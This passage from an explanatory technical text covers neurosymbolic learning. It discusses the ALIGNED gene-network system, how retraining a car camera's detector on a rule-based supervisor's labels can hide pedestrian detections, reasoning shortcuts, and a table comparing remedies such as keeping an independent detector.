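- The third uses a weight for each gene, which is high if the gene is well documented and the data rarely contradict what the knowledge base predicts for it. With a weight of 0.8, choosing the network costs 0.8 and choosing the knowledge base costs 0.2.

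The weights depend partly on a count of past conflicts for each gene, which is a kind of conflict log. Replacing them with random weights on one human dataset lowered the F1 score for agreement with the experiments from 0.510 to 0.407. Agreement with the knowledge base rose from 0.417 to 0.619, so the system relied too much on its prior knowledge.

ALIGNED then retrains the network on the combined predictions and adjusts the knowledge base to fit them. To keep the adjustments small, it minimises

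*prediction error* + *λ* × *sum of the absolute changes to the relationships*

where *λ* sets how costly a change is. A penalty on squared changes would make very small changes almost free and so encourage many of them. With absolute changes, even the first small step has a cost, so most relationships stay exactly as they were unless the data give a strong enough reason to alter them.

The table shows the results for the bacterium *E. coli*, again as F1 scores.

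| Stage | Agreement with experiments | Agreement with knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 0.377 | 0.361 |
| After the adaptor chooses sources | 0.388 | 0.371 |
| After the first revision of the knowledge base | 0.388 | 0.452 |
| After a second round of both steps | 0.388 | 0.535 |

Predictions of the experiments improved only slightly, while agreement with the knowledge base improved much more. Revising the knowledge base did not change the score for the experiments, so the gain in agreement seems to come mostly from making the knowledge fit the predictions more closely. This does not show that the revised knowledge is true.

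In a separate, more direct test, the researchers generated artificial data from a network of 113,056 gene relationships, then randomly added and removed relationships in the network. ALIGNED's revision method recovered the original network with an F1 score above 0.7 even when they had corrupted 40% of it. These errors were random, like the damaged "landmarks" described earlier, whereas errors in real knowledge bases tend to be systematic.

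On the human dataset, agreement with the experiments was also lower with real knowledge (0.510) than with a randomly constructed knowledge base (0.561), which the adaptor mostly ignored in favor of the network. An engineer who borrows this design for a supervisor should therefore track accuracy separately from agreement with the rules.

### How retraining can hide a conflict

ALIGNED's network learns partly from labels that came from the knowledge base. Hu and colleagues warn that in abductive learning, training on corrected labels can reinforce a mistake. For a supervisor, it can also destroy the evidence that a rule is wrong.

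Suppose the engineer retrains the camera's detector on the 25 logged encounters and many like them, using the supervisor's label "nobody there" for all of them. The detector can then learn not to report people in scenes with crash barriers and wide lanes, which are common in motorway images. Suppose it now makes 1 false report in 10,000 encounters but detects only 10% of the pedestrians on motorways. If 16 people are still on the carriageway, the log will contain about 3 vetoes instead of 25. The engineer may see this as a great improvement, although the camera now misses 14 of the 16 people.

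Retraining also makes a frame with no report much weaker evidence that the road is empty. Before retraining, the camera missed only 5% of pedestrians, so a frame with no report divided the odds of a pedestrian by about 20. Afterwards, it divides them by only about 1.1. If the engineer retrains the second sensor in the same way, the two sensors will agree that the road is empty because both have learned the rule. A supervisor that treats this agreement as independent confirmation counts the rule three times, once as prior knowledge and once through each sensor.

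Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, prove that wrong labels can become permanent in a simplified version of abductive learning where several sets of labels fit the rules. Suppose the rules require exactly one of "pedestrian" and "red light" to be correct, and the image shows a pedestrian. The network gives "red light" a probability of 0.8 and "pedestrian" 0.2.

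The combination "red light, no pedestrian" has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and "pedestrian, no red light" has 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The other combinations break the rule. Conditioning on the rule therefore raises the probability of the wrong answer, "red light", from 80% to 0.64 ÷ 0.68, or 94%, and the network trains towards that figure.

The total of 0.68 is the probability that the network's labels satisfy the rules. Gao and Jiang prove that once this total exceeds one half, further training of this kind never changes the chosen labels, whether they are right or wrong. The proof assumes that any two permitted sets of labels differ in at least two places, as they do here, and that the size of each training step is limited. In their experiments, two common training algorithms, SGD and Adam, settled on different labels from the same data. A high rate of agreement with the rules therefore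 does not prove that the labels are correct, and may mean that training can no longer correct them.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a system making accurate predictions that comply with its prior knowledge by giving its concepts the wrong meanings. In their example, a car must stop for pedestrians and red lights. The rule requires the same action for both, so a network trained only on the correct action need not learn to distinguish them.

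This can happen even if the rule is complete and correct, and even if the training data contain no errors and cover every combination of pedestrians and lights. The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network with different rules. Marconato and colleagues imagine an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. If its network labels pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance will drive on when people are in the road.

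The retrained motorway camera has a related fault, but the rule is also wrong there. In both cases the system stops producing conflicts because its labels fit the rules, so an engineer who looks only for rule violations finds none.

Several checks can reveal a shortcut. If people have labelled some of the concepts, the engineer can count how often the network confuses each one with another. Without labels, the engineer can train several networks to make the same decisions and compare their concepts. If one network labels the person "pedestrian" and another "red light", the training data did not determine what the concepts mean. Software can also estimate how many shortcuts a task allows before anyone trains a network on it.

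### Comparing the remedies

The table compares six remedies. Marconato and colleagues review the first five as ways to prevent or expose reasoning shortcuts. The last addresses the loss of independence through retraining.

| Remedy | How it helps | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts directly | Training penalises each wrong concept | Labels are expensive, and unlabelled combinations may stay wrong |
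| Label a few typical examples of each concept | The network compares new inputs with these examples | The concepts must form distinct groups |
| Add rules that separate the concepts | Fewer wrong meanings fit the rules | Somebody has to find a suitable true rule |
| Train on several tasks at once | Fewer wrong meanings fit all the tasks | Each task needs its own correct answers |
| Compare several networks | Disagreement identifies doubtful concepts | Doubtful concepts remain uncorrected |
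| Keep one detector untouched by the rules | Conflicts with the rules remain visible | A conflict does not show which side is wrong |

Direct labels are the most dependable remedy for wrong meanings, but they don't always work. In the tests that Marconato and colleagues summarise, direct labels and typical examples each prevented every shortcut in digit addition and in two sets of puzzles with simple shapes, but neither prevented every shortcut on a dataset of real driving scenes.

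Adding rules or tasks requires fewer concept labels. A rule that a traffic light can't be red and green at once stops the network from labelling a pedestrian beside a green light as a red light. With handwritten digits, reading a 4 and a 5 as a 3 and a 6 gives the right sum but the wrong product, so adding a multiplication task would expose the mistake. However, Gao and Jiang prove that training can produce wrong labels even when only the correct ones satisfy all the rules. Extra rules and tasks also can't help if the motorway rule itself is false.

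Comparing networks can reduce the amount of labelling needed, because people can concentrate on the concepts on which the networks' predictions differ. One such method, bears, deliberately trains its networks to learn different shortcuts, and 5 to 10 networks are enough in practice. This would not work for cameras all trained on the supervisor's corrections, because they would make the same mistake.

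A separate detector avoids that problem if the engineer trains it only on labels from people who looked at the raw data without knowing the supervisor's conclusion. It can run alongside the main detector, or on stored data overnight if the car lacks the computing power. If the main detector's conflicts fall from 25 to 3 while the separate detector still produces 25, the retraining has probably hidden the problem. The separate detector will also make mistakes and need new human labels as roads, vehicles and clothing change.

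The conflict log is a good source of such labels because it contains the cases where the detector and the rule disagree. In the example, the engineer would add 15 images labelled "pedestrian" and 10 labelled with whatever they show. Training on these could reduce false reports without teaching the detector that motorways never have pedestrians on them.

It is also better to change the detector and the rule at different times. If an engineer retrains the camera and adds an exception to the motorway rule in the same update, a lower count of conflicts will be as hard to interpret as Uber's simulation after the Tempe crash. After each change, the engineer has to remeasure the camera's false-report rate and recalculate the expected number of vetoes to have a valid baseline for the next count.
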